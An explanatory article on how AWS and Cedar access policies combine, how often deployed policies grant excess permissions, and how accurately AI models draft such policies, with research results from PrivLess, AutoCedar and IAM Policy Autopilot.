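# Can automated reasoning help people judge what an AI-written access policy permits?

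## What is an access policy, and why is its effect hard to read from its text?

An access policy is a set of rules that determines which requests a computer system allows and which it denies. Cloud platforms use these policies to control who may read a stored file, delete a database or start a server. The part of the platform that stores and applies them is called identity and access management (IAM). People used to write the policies by hand, but AI models and agents now draft them too, sometimes from a plain-language request and sometimes as part of building an application. A human overseer then has to approve, reject or audit the draft. To do this, the overseer must work out what the policy permits, which is hard even for short policies.

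Mistakes in an access policy can expose private data. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) cite misconfigurations that exposed customer data at Dow Jones, Verizon and Microsoft's Azure Cosmos DB. The systems in those incidents followed their configuration exactly, but the configuration did not match what the administrators believed they had written.

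### Requests and rules

Vatsa and colleagues write an access request, meaning a single attempt at access, as four items, (δ, a, r, e). The principal δ is the user, program or service making the request; a is the action; r is the resource; and e is the circumstances, such as the network address the request comes from. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, the user john might ask to perform `s3:GetObject` (read a file from the S3 storage service) on `report.txt` after logging in with a password and a code from his phone.

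In the AWS policy language, a policy consists of rules called statements. Each statement has an effect, either Allow or Deny, and specifies the principals, actions and resources it applies to. It may also include conditions. A sample policy from AWS lets a user list and retrieve confidential files stored in a bucket (a named container for files) if the user has logged in with multi-factor authentication. If the user has not, the statement does not apply and the user cannot access the files.

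They stay closed because AWS denies requests by default. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* calls it an "implicit deny" when no statement matches a request, and an "explicit deny" when a Deny statement matches it. An explicit deny overrides every Allow for the same request, a convention called deny-overrides. The order of the statements does not matter, so a reader who goes from top to bottom cannot stop at the first match.

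Vatsa and colleagues put both conventions into one formula. For a policy P made of rules ρ, the requests it allows are

$$\mathrm{Allow}(P)=\{(\delta,a,r,e) : \exists \rho_i\in P,\ \rho_i(\delta,a,r,e)=\mathrm{Allow}\ \text{ and }\ \nexists \rho_j\in P,\ \rho_j(\delta,a,r,e)=\mathrm{Deny}\}$$

An access policy permits every request that matches at least one allow rule and no deny rule. This applies to all possible requests, including those nobody has ever made, and the set of permitted requests can be infinite because file names can in theory have any length. The policy's text doesn't list this set, so the reader has to work it out from the rules. A policy analyzer does the same by translating the rules into logic and passing them to a solver.

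### A musician's storage policy

Vatsa and colleagues give a small example. A musician keeps songs and lyrics in an S3 bucket and wants the public to be able to read some of them. The first draft of the policy allows anyone to read everything and also denies everyone the reading of anything. By deny-overrides it permits nothing. The musician then edits the deny rule, and the policy becomes:

| Effect | Principal | Action | Which resources |
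|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | `*` (anyone) | `s3:GetObject` | Resource: `*` (everything) |
| Deny | `*` (anyone) | `s3:GetObject` | NotResource: `mp3s/A1/*.mp3`, `lyrics/A1/*.txt` |

The resource names are abbreviated. A live policy would use full Amazon Resource Names, which for S3 begin with `arn:aws:s3:::` followed by the bucket name.

The allow rule matches every attempt by anyone to read any file. The deny rule uses NotResource, which, according to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, matches every resource except those specified, so it blocks every attempt to read a file that fits neither pattern. Together, the two rules let anyone read only files whose names start with `mp3s/A1/` and end in `.mp3`, or start with `lyrics/A1/` and end in `.txt`. The policy does not permit uploading or deleting, because no rule allows them.

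That is what the musician wanted, but the policy achieves it with a double negative, by denying access to everything outside a list. The two patterns appear only in the Deny statement, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that the policy blocks those songs. If the element were Resource instead of NotResource, the deny rule would match only the listed files, and the public could read the whole bucket except the songs and lyrics meant for release.

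| A member of the public tries to | With NotResource | With Resource |
|---|---|---|
| read `mp3s/A1/single.mp3` | allowed | denied |
| read `lyrics/A1/single.txt` | allowed | denied |
| read `mp3s/A1/unreleased/demo.mp3` | allowed | denied |
| read `mp3s/A2/single.mp3` | denied | allowed |
| read `contracts/label.pdf` | denied | allowed |
| upload `mp3s/A1/single.mp3` | denied | denied |

The third row may surprise people who are used to folders, because on many command lines an asterisk stops at the next slash. According to the Resource entry in AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, an asterisk in a policy can stand for any characters, including slashes, which have no special significance in a resource name. The pattern `bucket/*/test/*` therefore matches `bucket/1/2/3/test/4/object.jpg`. Likewise, the musician's policy would make public any demos kept in a subfolder of `mp3s/A1/`.

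Wildcards in the action element also permit more than they appear to. `s3:*` covers 106 actions, according to *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026), and most applications need only a small subset. Some wildcards don't appear in the policy's text. When a policy attached to a user or role contains an incomplete resource name, AWS fills in the missing fields with asterisks, so `arn:aws:sqs` means every message queue in every region and account.

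NotAction and NotPrincipal, like NotResource, work by exclusion. NotAction matches every action except those listed, so in an Allow statement it permits every applicable action the author did not think to list. NotPrincipal exempts the principals it names from a denial that applies to everyone else, and AWS supports it only with Deny. These elements keep policies short, and a Deny with NotResource covers new folders without further editing. But such a Deny grants nothing by itself. In AWS's example, a statement denies a payroll team access to all of S3 except one payroll folder, and the team still cannot open that folder until another statement allows it.

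### Several policies at once

The musician's policy has stood alone so far, but in a working account it would apply alongside others. AWS supports nine types of policy, and four of them grant access. Identity-based policies attach to users, groups and roles (a role is an identity that people or programs can take on temporarily), resource-based policies attach to things such as buckets, and access control lists and resource shares open resources to other accounts. The other five only limit access. A permissions boundary caps what identity-based policies can give one user or role, and a session policy caps a temporary session. Service control policies and resource control policies cap access across a whole organization, and an endpoint policy restricts traffic through a particular network entry point.

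AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that, within one account, either an identity-based or a resource-based policy is normally enough to grant a request. The request must also fall within any boundaries and organization-wide limits, and an explicit deny in any policy overrides every grant. As a first approximation, the effective scope (the full set of requests that all the policies in force together allow) is the union of the grants, restricted to what every limit permits, minus every explicit denial.

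The musician could have avoided the double negative by writing a single rule that allows anyone to read files matching the two patterns. Taken alone, the one-rule and two-rule policies are semantically equivalent, meaning that they allow exactly the same requests. Their effects can differ when another policy also applies. If the musician's manager has an identity-based policy that allows reading the whole bucket, the manager can open `contracts/label.pdf` under the one-rule version, because the identity-based policy allows it and nothing forbids it. Under the two-rule version, AWS refuses the request because the Deny applies to every principal, including the manager.

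The approximation also has exceptions. One depends on whether a resource-based policy names a user, a role, or a single session of that role. According to AWS (2025), a grant that names a user directly holds even if that user's permissions boundary does not include the action. The boundary does limit a grant that names a role, but not one that names a session of that role. An overseer who knows that a boundary exists could reasonably assume that it applies in all three cases.

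Access across accounts is harder still to judge. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace, in account 111, that requests to read from a bucket called Photo in account 222. AWS allows the request if the bucket's policy grants read access to account 111 and Ace's own policy allows the read. If either policy is missing, AWS denies the request. The bucket's policy never names Ace, so evaluating it alone, with Ace as the requester, gives a denial. The request succeeds with both policies in place because the bucket's owner has trusted account 111 as a whole, and that account's administrator has passed the trust on to Ace. Readers therefore can't get the right answer by judging each policy separately and combining the results, and have to follow the delegation from one policy to the other.

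Even AWS had trouble stating the combined logic in prose. Barnett and colleagues at AWS wrote a program from the public documentation and built a separate logical model of the authorization engine. They compared both with the engine on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests. The model agreed with the engine every time, but the program missed two edge cases, one of them about NotPrincipal combined with a permissions boundary. Until AWS changed the documentation in response, a careful overseer who followed it could have reached a wrong answer.

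Sometimes the overseer doesn't see the relevant text, because a configuration can attach a managed policy, a ready-made policy that the cloud provider maintains, by name alone. One such policy, ReadOnlyAccess, covers 3,061 actions and has gone through 113 versions since 2019, according to IAMTrail's *ReadOnlyAccess* (2026), a page from a service that tracks changes to managed policies. Its wildcards allow reading stored parameters and function settings, which often contain passwords and keys, so the policy's name is accurate but a poor guide to the risk. A managed policy can also change after the overseer approves it. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021, AWS inadvertently added permission to read stored files to a managed policy for its support service, which should have had access only to metadata.

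### What a holder can reach

A policy grants certain requests, but whether a request is allowed depends on all the policies in force together. A holder may also be able to change those policies first and then make a request that they would previously have denied.

AWS's page on NotResource warns about a statement that allows all actions on all resources except a bucket named HRBucket. The statement does not itself grant access to HRBucket, but it lets the holder gain that access. Users and their policies are also resources, so the holder can add a policy to their own user that allows access to HRBucket, and then open the bucket. AWS correctly allows each request, because the holder's policies permit it at the time.

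The same can happen if the musician gives an assistant permission to edit the bucket's policy and nothing else. The assistant cannot read `contracts/label.pdf` at first, but can delete the Deny statement and then read the file.

In general, let S be all the policies in force and Allow(S) their effective scope. If a request in Allow(S) changes S to S′, the holder can also make any request in Allow(S′), including requests that change the policies again. Reachable access is the total of all these requests. Security engineers call this process privilege escalation, and Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that 18.8% of the applications they measured held permissions that allow it without needing them. A reviewer who looks only at file permissions may therefore miss the most important lines, the few about managing identities. A limit that the holder cannot edit, such as an organization-wide policy under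 someone else's control, still applies at every step of an escalation.

### Where agent-written policies come from

An agent-written policy is an access policy that an AI model or agent has drafted. Agents write some of these policies during ordinary software work. Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied applications that developers deploy from a configuration file, which declares both the program's functions and their permissions. A coding agent that builds such an application also writes its policy, which the overseer sees as a few lines in a much longer change. Cloud providers now equip coding assistants for this work; AWS (2026), for example, publishes reusable IAM skills for them.

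Other policies come from services that turn plain language into rules, many of which govern what AI agents may do with their tools. AgentCore Policy, part of the AWS platform for running agents, creates policies from natural language and checks each call an agent makes before the call runs, according to Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. It became generally available in March 2026 (AWSInsider, *AWS Release Radar*, 2026). On December 1, 2026, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, which converts a customer's guidelines into rules for agents and uses mathematical proof to check that agents stay within them (Wheatley, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, 2026). *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Greenlight also looks for gaps and conflicts among the rules,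 including combinations of access that would let an agent do something unintended.

This sort of proof concerns the rules as written, which may not be the rules the customer intended. Even a small slip in translating a request into a policy can make them differ. Vatsa and colleagues imagine a request to let developers read project files. A model might write the pattern `project-*` where `project-data/*` was meant. Both patterns look reasonable, but the first also gives access to everything else whose name begins with `project-`.

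### The overseer's question

An overseer understands a policy if they can say which requests it allows. Researchers can measure this because every request has a right answer, whereas people can disagree about whether a policy is good, since that depends on what the organization wants. To test understanding, researchers can show someone a policy and a list of requests and count the correct verdicts. They can also ask for a description of everything the policy allows and compare it with the computed set of allowed requests, or show an old and a new version and ask which requests the change newly allows or blocks.

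The two errors have different consequences. An overseer who believes that a policy denies a request it allows will approve a policy with a security hole. The opposite error causes an outage, or leads someone to loosen a policy that already worked.

A score also depends heavily on which requests the researchers pick. Someone who thinks the asterisk stops at a slash will judge `mp3s/A1/single.mp3` and `contracts/label.pdf` correctly, and will get full marks on any test that leaves out subfolders. The test also has to specify its scope. The answer to "Can the manager read the contract?" may depend on whether the question covers only the bucket's policy or the manager's own policy as well, and it can change again if the manager is allowed to edit policies.

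## How often do policies in use grant more than their owners need or intend?

Yeboah-Duako and Datta looked for overprivilege, meaning permissions beyond those the holder needs, in 789 serverless applications on AWS and found it in 376 of them, or 47.7%. A serverless application is a set of small functions that the cloud provider runs on demand, and a policy sets which other services each function may use. The result doesn't show whether the owners knew about the excess or wanted it. That is harder to determine, and most research in this area doesn't examine it.

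### How the researchers worked out what an application needs

In October 2025, Yeboah-Duako and Datta collected public GitHub repositories that had at least ten stars and used the Serverless Framework, a deployment tool. This let them compare any policy in the configuration file with the code.

Their program, PrivLess, starts at each function and traces the calls the code can make to AWS, including calls in other modules the function relies on. It then looks up the permission each call requires. For example, reading a particular version of a stored file requires `s3:GetObjectVersion` rather than `s3:GetObject`. No provider publishes a complete table of these requirements, so the researchers compiled one from AWS's documentation, software libraries and ready-made policies. Finally, PrivLess expands each wildcard in the developer's policy into the actions it covers and compares the permissions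 the policy grants with those the code requires.

The tracing misses calls that go through some third-party libraries, and a function may need a permission, such as writing to a log, that never appears as a call in its code. PrivLess therefore keeps a permission that has no matching call if the function already uses that service, the permission fits the function's pattern of reading or writing, and no other function in the application was found to need it. It also ignores any permission that a function seems to need but the policy doesn't grant, because it assumes the developer's policy works. As a result, the study can find policies that grant too much but not policies that grant too little.

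To check the reduced policies, the researchers ran four applications with the original policies and then with the reduced ones. In an emulator of AWS, 29 of 31 functions behaved the same way both times, counting those that failed both times. On AWS itself, 21 of 31 did, and deployment problems accounted for most of the others. The researchers traced only one failure to the removal of a permission that PrivLess should have kept.

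The sample is published code, which is not quite the same as policies in use. For example, one of the applications the researchers examined closely is a starter template for new projects. They also had to leave out most of what they collected, because only 886 of the 2,244 AWS applications in the supported programming languages contained a function with a policy. They did not sort the policies by whether a person or an AI model wrote them, so the 47.7% figure covers an unknown mix of the two.

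### Why the averages are so large

The size of the excess is less certain. Yeboah-Duako and Datta report in their introduction that the average application held 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. Their results section lists totals of 538,390 permissions granted and 1,896 needed, or about 682 and 2.4 per application. The introduction's figures may be averages per function instead, since dividing the totals by the 1,293 functions in the sample gives about 416 and 1.5. Either way, developers granted more than 250 permissions for each one the code needed.

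The typical application is much less extreme. At the median, developers granted 9 permissions and the code needed 1. The average is higher because a single wildcard can add hundreds of actions. If nine applications grant 10 permissions each and a tenth grants 3,000, the average is 309, although no application is anywhere near it. Much the same happened in this sample:

| | No wildcard in the actions | At least one wildcard |
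|---|---|---|
| Applications | 605 | 184 |
| Share with excess permissions | 44.1% | 59.2% |
| Average permissions granted | 14.72 | 2,877.62 |
| Share of all permissions granted | about 2% | about 98% |

Fewer than a quarter of the applications held nearly all the permissions. Removing wildcards would greatly reduce the average, but it would not make overprivilege rare, since 44.1% of the applications without wildcards also had excess permissions.

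The way permissions are counted also makes the surplus look larger. One of the applications manages photos and gives the same 29 permissions to each of its 18 functions, for a reported total of 522. PrivLess removes seven face recognition permissions that no function uses, leaving 22. The researchers report this as a reduction from 522 to 22, or 95.8%, but the 522 counts each permission once per function, while the 22 counts each permission once for the whole application. Counted per function both times, the total falls from 522 to 396, a reduction of 24%, so the surplus is real but much smaller than reported. If the totals for the full sample mix the two counts in the same way, they exaggerate the surplus too. Wildcards are also hard to size, since the paper gives 106 actions for `s3:*` in one place and 229 in another.

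However, the count covers only actions, not resources. An application that needs to read one bucket but is allowed to read every bucket in the account counts as having no excess permissions, because reading is the same action either way. In 354 of the 789 applications, the policy used a bare asterisk for the resource at least once.

The figure of 18.8% for applications with unneeded privilege-escalation rights is also doubtful, because the paper counts 93 such applications, which is 11.8% of 789. The researchers identified these rights mainly from keywords in the permissions' names, so they counted applications with permissions that could help an attacker, without testing whether an attacker could use them to take over anything.

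### The 99.8% figure for GitHub workflows

The rate is much higher for GitHub workflows, which are scripts that build, test and release software automatically. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 workflows were overprivileged, and a Microsoft analysis in which identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. The 1% figure measures use, which isn't the same as need. A permission to restore backups may go unused for years and still be necessary.

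The 99.8% figure comes from Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), who collected 447,238 workflow files from 213,854 repositories for *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*. GitHub gives each workflow run a temporary token, a credential for acting on the repository. At the time, the token could both read and write unless the developer restricted it with a `permissions` entry in the workflow file. Only 900 files had such an entry. Koishybayev and colleagues counted all the others as overprivileged without checking whether each workflow needed to write, so the figure in effect measures how often developers left the default unchanged.

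Nearly everyone was likely to leave the default token permissions in place, because GitHub (2021) introduced control over them only in April of that year and the researchers' data ended in July. The same release let administrators change the default for a whole repository or organization. A workflow file would not show that change, so some of the workflows in the 99.8% may have had read-only tokens.

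The sample also leaned towards workflows with a reason to use write access, because the researchers found repositories through events that GitHub's automation account had created. This method left out repositories whose workflows neither changed the repository nor used GitHub's API.

There is still good reason to think that unneeded write access was common. In February 2023, GitHub (2023) called its old default too permissive and made read-only tokens the default for new organizations and repositories, but did not change existing ones. In June, GitHub (2023) reported that "a significant number" of workflows still had write access through default settings without needing it, which is a much weaker claim than 99.8%. It also released a tool that watches a workflow run and recommends the minimum permissions.

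Any such percentage depends on what the researchers count as a fault. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) compares security scanners on 596 workflows. The scanners interpreted weaknesses differently, so they reported different kinds and numbers of them.

### Storage that anyone can open

Publicly readable storage offers better evidence about intention. New S3 buckets were already private by default in 2018, so if strangers could list a bucket's files, someone, or a program acting for them, had changed its permissions. In *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (2018), Continella, Polino and colleagues searched for buckets by guessing names, crawling websites and checking records of internet addresses. Of the 240,461 buckets they found, 11.01% let anyone list the files, 8.46% let anyone read them and 2.29% let anyone write to the bucket.

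For *Stratosphere* (2021), Cable, Gregory and colleagues found 2.1 million storage buckets on Amazon, Google and Alibaba. About 173,000 let anyone list their files. The paper reports this share as 13%, but its counts give 8.2%. Neither study gives a rate for all cloud storage, because nobody outside the providers has a full list of buckets, and a search finds only those whose names people can guess or have already leaked.

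Organizations make many of these buckets public on purpose, to host websites and share data sets. After the exposure at Dow Jones, Amazon emailed the administrator of every AWS account that had a public bucket, according to AUSCERT (2018), an Australian computer emergency response team. Amazon acknowledged that there are good reasons for public access and asked customers to check for buckets they had opened by mistake.

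Cable and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by comparing file names with 60 patterns typical of sensitive material, such as private keys and database dumps. They found matches in 10.6% of the public buckets. For ethical reasons they did not open the files, so they could not confirm that the contents were sensitive.

Among the public Amazon buckets whose access lists the researchers could read, 13% let anyone add or delete files, which is hard to explain as a deliberate choice. Continella and colleagues report that in February 2018 a Los Angeles Times site served its visitors a script that mined cryptocurrency, because the bucket behind the site let anyone overwrite its files.

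Cable and colleagues also found 636 private Amazon buckets whose permissions anyone could change. A stranger could get into one by first changing its permissions, as the musician's assistant could. An owner who checked only whether the bucket was public would have wrongly concluded that strangers couldn't get in.

A permission's name can also mislead an owner. S3 has a group called "Authenticated User", which an owner might reasonably take to mean the company's own logged-in staff. According to Censys' *It's Raining Buckets*, the group covers anyone with an AWS account, including a free one, and mistakes with it have caused large exposures. An owner who made this mistake would have read the rule but misunderstood its scope, and that kind of error matters when an overseer approves a policy.

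### Surplus permission and mistaken belief

Most of the numbers above don't show that anyone misunderstood a policy. A permission is surplus when the software using the policy doesn't need it, and an owner can grant many such permissions while understanding the policy perfectly. A reader can also misjudge a policy that has no surplus permissions, such as the musician's.

The excess permissions in the applications Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied could have several explanations. In 699 of the 789 applications, all the functions shared one policy. This is less work than writing a policy for each function, and a developer might knowingly accept the extra access. In a restaurant-ordering application, 517 of the 570 permissions came from `codedeploy:*`, which covers tools for releasing new versions. The functions never call those tools while running, so someone may have put the permissions in the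 wrong place or kept them all together for convenience. The face-recognition permissions in the photo application could belong to a feature that the developer planned but never built, or later removed. With GitHub's default tokens, the owner may never have considered how much access to grant.

Researchers can learn more by telling owners about a problem and seeing what they do. El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, did this with credentials they found in open buckets. They searched an index of 453,296 open buckets at four cloud providers for the types of file that often contain passwords and access keys, then tested automatically whether the credentials still worked, and 215 did. This is a minimum, since they looked only for credentials they could test without intruding. They identified the owners in 160 cases and reported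 the leaks to them. Over the next five months, owners acted on 95 of these reports.

El Yadmani and colleagues conclude that the leaks were largely unintentional. This is convincing for the 95 cases, because owners who had published a working credential on purpose would have little reason to withdraw it when told. The owners' mistake is less clear. In 70 of the cases, they left the bucket open but revoked the credential, restricted the file or did both. Some of those owners probably wanted the bucket to be public, in which case the access rule was what they intended and they were mistaken about what they had stored in the bucket. In the other 25 cases, the owner also closed the bucket, which suggests that the access itself was a mistake.

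One government case comes closer to showing that an owner was wrong about who had access. A file in an open bucket held credentials that gave access to 230 other buckets. The owner admitted the problem and restricted the file a day after the report, but six days later El Yadmani and colleagues found it public again. They suspect that an automated system kept publishing it with the wrong permissions. If so, the owner presumably thought the file was still restricted when it was public.

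It is unclear why 65 of the reports led to no action. The messages may have gone to spam folders, or the organizations may have abandoned the buckets. A few buckets could be decoys that security teams had set up to attract intruders. Cable and colleagues had similar difficulty interpreting 4,769 public buckets in which strangers had left files warning that anyone could write to them. In 46% of cases, the owner kept uploading other files, sometimes for years. Cable and colleagues take this to mean that the owners hadn't noticed the warnings, but automatic uploads would produce the same pattern. Either way, it is evidence that owners weren't looking at their buckets, rather than that they looked and misunderstood what they saw.

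Outsiders can also be wrong about what an owner intended. Koishybayev and colleagues contacted 333 repositories whose workflow files appeared to expose passwords or other secrets. Most did not answer, and only 11 confirmed an accident. Some maintainers replied that they had deliberately published a project token for a service that collects feedback on an application's appearance. Publishing it was the only way to let outside contributors' copies of the project use the service without giving them all the project's other secrets. Yeboah-Duako and Datta emailed the owners of five applications in June 2026 and received no reply.

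None of these researchers asked owners what they thought a policy allowed before telling them what it actually allowed. The studies therefore can't show how often owners misjudge their policies, though they do establish that excess permissions are common and that at least some exposures were unintended.

None of these studies measured agent-written policies separately, and how accurately AI models write policies is a question for other experiments. But when an agent chose the wildcard, the overseer's own convenience no longer explains why it is there. The overseer either noticed the extra access and accepted it, misread the policy, or approved it without reading it. An accurate summary of what the policy permits would help most with misreading. It would add nothing for an overseer who knowingly accepted the access, and it would help one who approved the policy unread only if they read the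 summary.

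## How accurate are the access policies that AI systems write?

In one of the stricter tests so far, an AI model working from written requirements produced a policy that allowed exactly the right requests in 132 of 200 cases (66%). Results in other experiments range from 0% to 100%. The experiments differ in their models and tasks, and also in what the researchers count as a correct policy.

### What counts as correct

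Validity is the easiest standard for a policy to meet. A valid policy follows the grammar of its language and refers only to things that exist, so the platform will accept it. Researchers can also check a policy's decisions on a sample of access requests. The strictest standard is semantic equivalence, which requires the policy to make the same decision on every request as a reference policy known to be right.

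A policy can be valid and decide every sample request correctly without being equivalent to the reference. Suppose an organization wants to let developers read the files in `project-data/` and do nothing else. The reference policy allows reading `project-data/*`, but the model writes `project-*`, the error described earlier.

| A developer tries to | Reference | Model's draft |
|---|---|---|
| read `project-data/plan.txt` | allowed | allowed |
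| read `project-data/2026/budget.csv` | allowed | allowed |
| delete `project-data/plan.txt` | denied | denied |
| read `payroll/june.csv` | denied | denied |
| read `project-keys/admin.txt` | denied | allowed |

The draft is valid, and a tester who tries only the first four requests will give it full marks. It is still wrong, because it also opens `project-keys/`. A draft P is equivalent to a reference R only if neither allows anything the other denies:

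$$\mathrm{Allow}(P)\setminus \mathrm{Allow}(R)=\varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Allow}(R)\setminus \mathrm{Allow}(P)=\varnothing$$

Researchers compare the AI's draft with a reference policy using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true and gives an example if it can. They use it to search for requests that only one of the two policies allows. If the draft allows a request that the reference policy denies, the draft grants too much. If it denies a request that the reference policy allows, it grants too little. When both happen, researchers call the two policies incomparable.

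An equivalence check fails a draft that exposes one obscure file just as it fails one that exposes everything. It also requires a reference policy, which researchers can write for an experiment but an overseer rarely has, because an organization that already had the right policy would not need a model to write it.

### Early results

In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) asked GPT-4 to write a policy to fit each of 100 lists of requests to allow or deny. All 100 policies were valid. On average, they correctly allowed or denied 83.82% of the requests, even though GPT-4 had been given those same requests.

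An engineer also described 47 policies loosely in plain English, and GPT-4 wrote a new policy from each description. Most of the new policies were incomparable with the originals, meaning that each allowed some requests the original denied and denied some it allowed. The researchers blamed imprecise descriptions, which they said made the new policies too broad, but that doesn't explain why the policies also denied requests the originals allowed. GPT-4 did better when the engineer used a structured notation, such as `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`.

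Newer models are much better at writing accurate policies, at least when they have a full description. In a later experiment, Vatsa and colleagues had models explain 587 AWS policies and then rebuild the policies from their own explanations. The best model, Grok 3, produced an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time, while models without step-by-step reasoning did so 15.4% to 45.8% of the time. One reasoning model succeeded only 36.0% of the time. People asking for a policy are unlikely to describe it as fully as a model that has just read it.

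### Settling the requirement before writing the policy

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, try to supply the missing reference. Their system, AutoCedar, turns written requirements into a precise target, has a reviewer approve it in small pieces, and only then asks a model for a policy. The policies are written in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS designed for mathematical analysis. A Cedar policy consists of permit and forbid rules, and forbid rules override permit rules. A separate schema defines the types of user, action and resource that rules can mention, and the attributes of each.

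In their example, another musician shares an album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download any track except those under embargo, and fans may stream released tracks. Everything else is denied.

A model first proposes the schema, one small declaration at a time, and a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects each one. Next, the model maps which sentences govern which requests, and the reviewer settles ambiguities. For example, "The producer may also download any track" could give the producer a separate right to download, or it could mean that only a band member who is also the producer may download. Finally, the model writes each requirement as a single Cedar condition. A program rejects conditions that cannot be right, such as one that allows no request at all, and the reviewer then sees a plain-English version of each remaining condition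 next to the original sentence.

From the approved pieces, AutoCedar calculates two kinds of bound. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow. Here one floor contains downloads by band members of tracks that are not under embargo, and another contains the same downloads by the producer. A ceiling limits what the policy may allow. For downloads, it rules out anyone who is neither in the band nor the producer, and every track under embargo. For each type of request q, such as users downloading tracks, let L be everything in the floors and U everything within the ceilings. The policy P must then satisfy

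$$L_q \subseteq \mathrm{Allow}(P)\cap q \subseteq U_q$$

In the example, the musician said that everything else is denied, so L and U are the same and the policy's effect is fixed. If a document doesn't specify whether its list is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer for an answer. If the reviewer leaves the list open, some requests can fall between the bounds, and the policy may allow or deny them.

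The model now writes the policy, and the solver checks it against every bound. When a check fails, AutoCedar sends the model an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy, with a counterexample if there is one. Vatsa and colleagues demonstrated this by deleting the embargo rule from a finished policy. The solver found a request in which the producer, who was not in the band, downloaded an embargoed track, and AutoCedar produced an instruction to tighten the policy. The model can't change the bounds to make a check pass. If all its attempts fail (20 by default), AutoCedar returns no policy.

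### What the AutoCedar experiments found

With a solver's help, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each met the formal target on all 221 tasks of a benchmark, in fewer than three attempts on average. Because the target was supplied in advance, the tasks didn't test whether a model can work out what someone wants.

The researchers varied the feedback on 100 of those tasks. GPT-5.5 met the target on 85 of them in a single attempt without being given the bounds. Giving it the bounds did not raise that number, but it cut the average number of failed checks from 15.58 to 0.27. With repeated attempts and the solver's ordinary output, GPT-5.5 met the target on 94 tasks, and with AutoCedar's fuller instructions it did so on all 100.

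The test with 200 cases is closer to the problem an overseer faces. Each case had a plain-language requirement and a reference policy that neither method had access to. GPT-6-Luna's policies matched the reference in 132 cases (66%) when it wrote them directly and in 178 (89%) when it used AutoCedar. Of the other 22 AutoCedar runs, three did not finish and 19 produced policies that passed every check against a target that was wrong.

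Most of this gain probably came from specifying the requirement precisely rather than from the repair loop. Vatsa and colleagues point out that a program could simply join the floors into a valid policy that passes any target AutoCedar has calculated. Both rates may also be higher than they would be in practice, because a model wrote the requirements from structured specifications, which made them more explicit than most real documents, and both methods received the correct schema.

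The researchers removed that second advantage in a test on three sets of real requirements by having each method write its own schema as well as the policy. They then translated requests into each schema by hand, where the schema could express them, and checked the decisions.

| Requirements | Requests | Direct: expressible | Direct: decided correctly | AutoCedar: expressible | AutoCedar: decided correctly |
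|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course registration | 67 | 47 | 42 | 58 | 58 |
| Conference management | 41 | 17 | 16 | 31 | 31 |
| Hospital records | 208 | 189 | 51 | 181 | 179 |

On the hospital requests, direct generation did worse than random guessing. Its schema used generic resources and broad actions, so it could express nearly every request but left out distinctions that the decisions depended on. For example, a schema with only "record" and "view" may not distinguish a patient opening their own prescription from a patient opening someone else's.

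All 189 decisions came from one policy with one schema, so the 138 mistakes are closer to a single design error than to separate errors. On the other two sets, direct generation decided 58 of 64 expressible requests correctly. The hospital result shows that a poor vocabulary can cause many wrong decisions, but three documents are too few to estimate how often this happens.

Fourteen readers who saw policies from both methods usually preferred AutoCedar's. But Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested AutoCedar with people approving the pieces, so it is unknown whether a busy overseer would catch a wrong piece or approve it.

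### Policies written from application code

A coding agent often has no written requirement, only the program that needs access. Its policy can still be tested by running the program and checking whether AWS refuses any request the program needs. In *IAM Policy Autopilot*, Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) call a policy sufficient if it lets the program run. They work at AWS, and the paper evaluates their own tool.

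Autopilot uses no AI model. Like PrivLess, it finds the calls to AWS in an application's code and looks up the permissions they require. It also adds permissions for calls that one AWS service makes to another. For example, uploading a file to an encrypted bucket can require permission to generate an encryption key, even if nothing in the code refers to encryption. Autopilot produces the same policy from the same code unless AWS's permission data has been updated.

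The researchers tested Autopilot on ten small applications, each written in four programming languages. Its policies were sufficient for nine of them. They also asked Claude Opus 4.6 for policies, using prompts with different instructions about resource names and running each prompt five times. In half of the trials, they added unrelated project files, since an agent might have such files in its context while it works.

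| Instruction about resource names | Sufficient, application code only | Sufficient, with unrelated files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 19% |
| Fill in the names, or use a wildcard if unsure | 90% | 83% |
| Always use a wildcard | 90% | 88% |

Without guidance, Claude often left placeholders such as `${BucketName}` in the policy, and these match no real bucket. One application failed in almost every trial, whichever instruction Claude was given, because Claude left out the encryption-key permission.

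To measure excess, Filieri and colleagues removed permissions until they found the smallest set of actions each application needed to run. Claude's policies averaged about 1.45 times that minimum and Autopilot's between 2.2 and 4.4 times, depending on the programming language. The best possible combination of AWS's ready-made policies averaged 51 times the minimum. Claude did well here, especially since the researchers requested only a working policy, not a minimal one. But this count, like PrivLess's, covers only actions, not resources.

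The researchers then tried the policies on 12 functions of a working chatbot and compared them with the ones its developers had written.

| Policy written by | Functions that ran in every trial | Actions granted across 12 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 11 | 586 |
| The chatbot's developers | already in use | 937 |
| Claude, no guidance on names | 1 | 420 |
| Claude, told to use wildcards if unsure | 11 | 814 |

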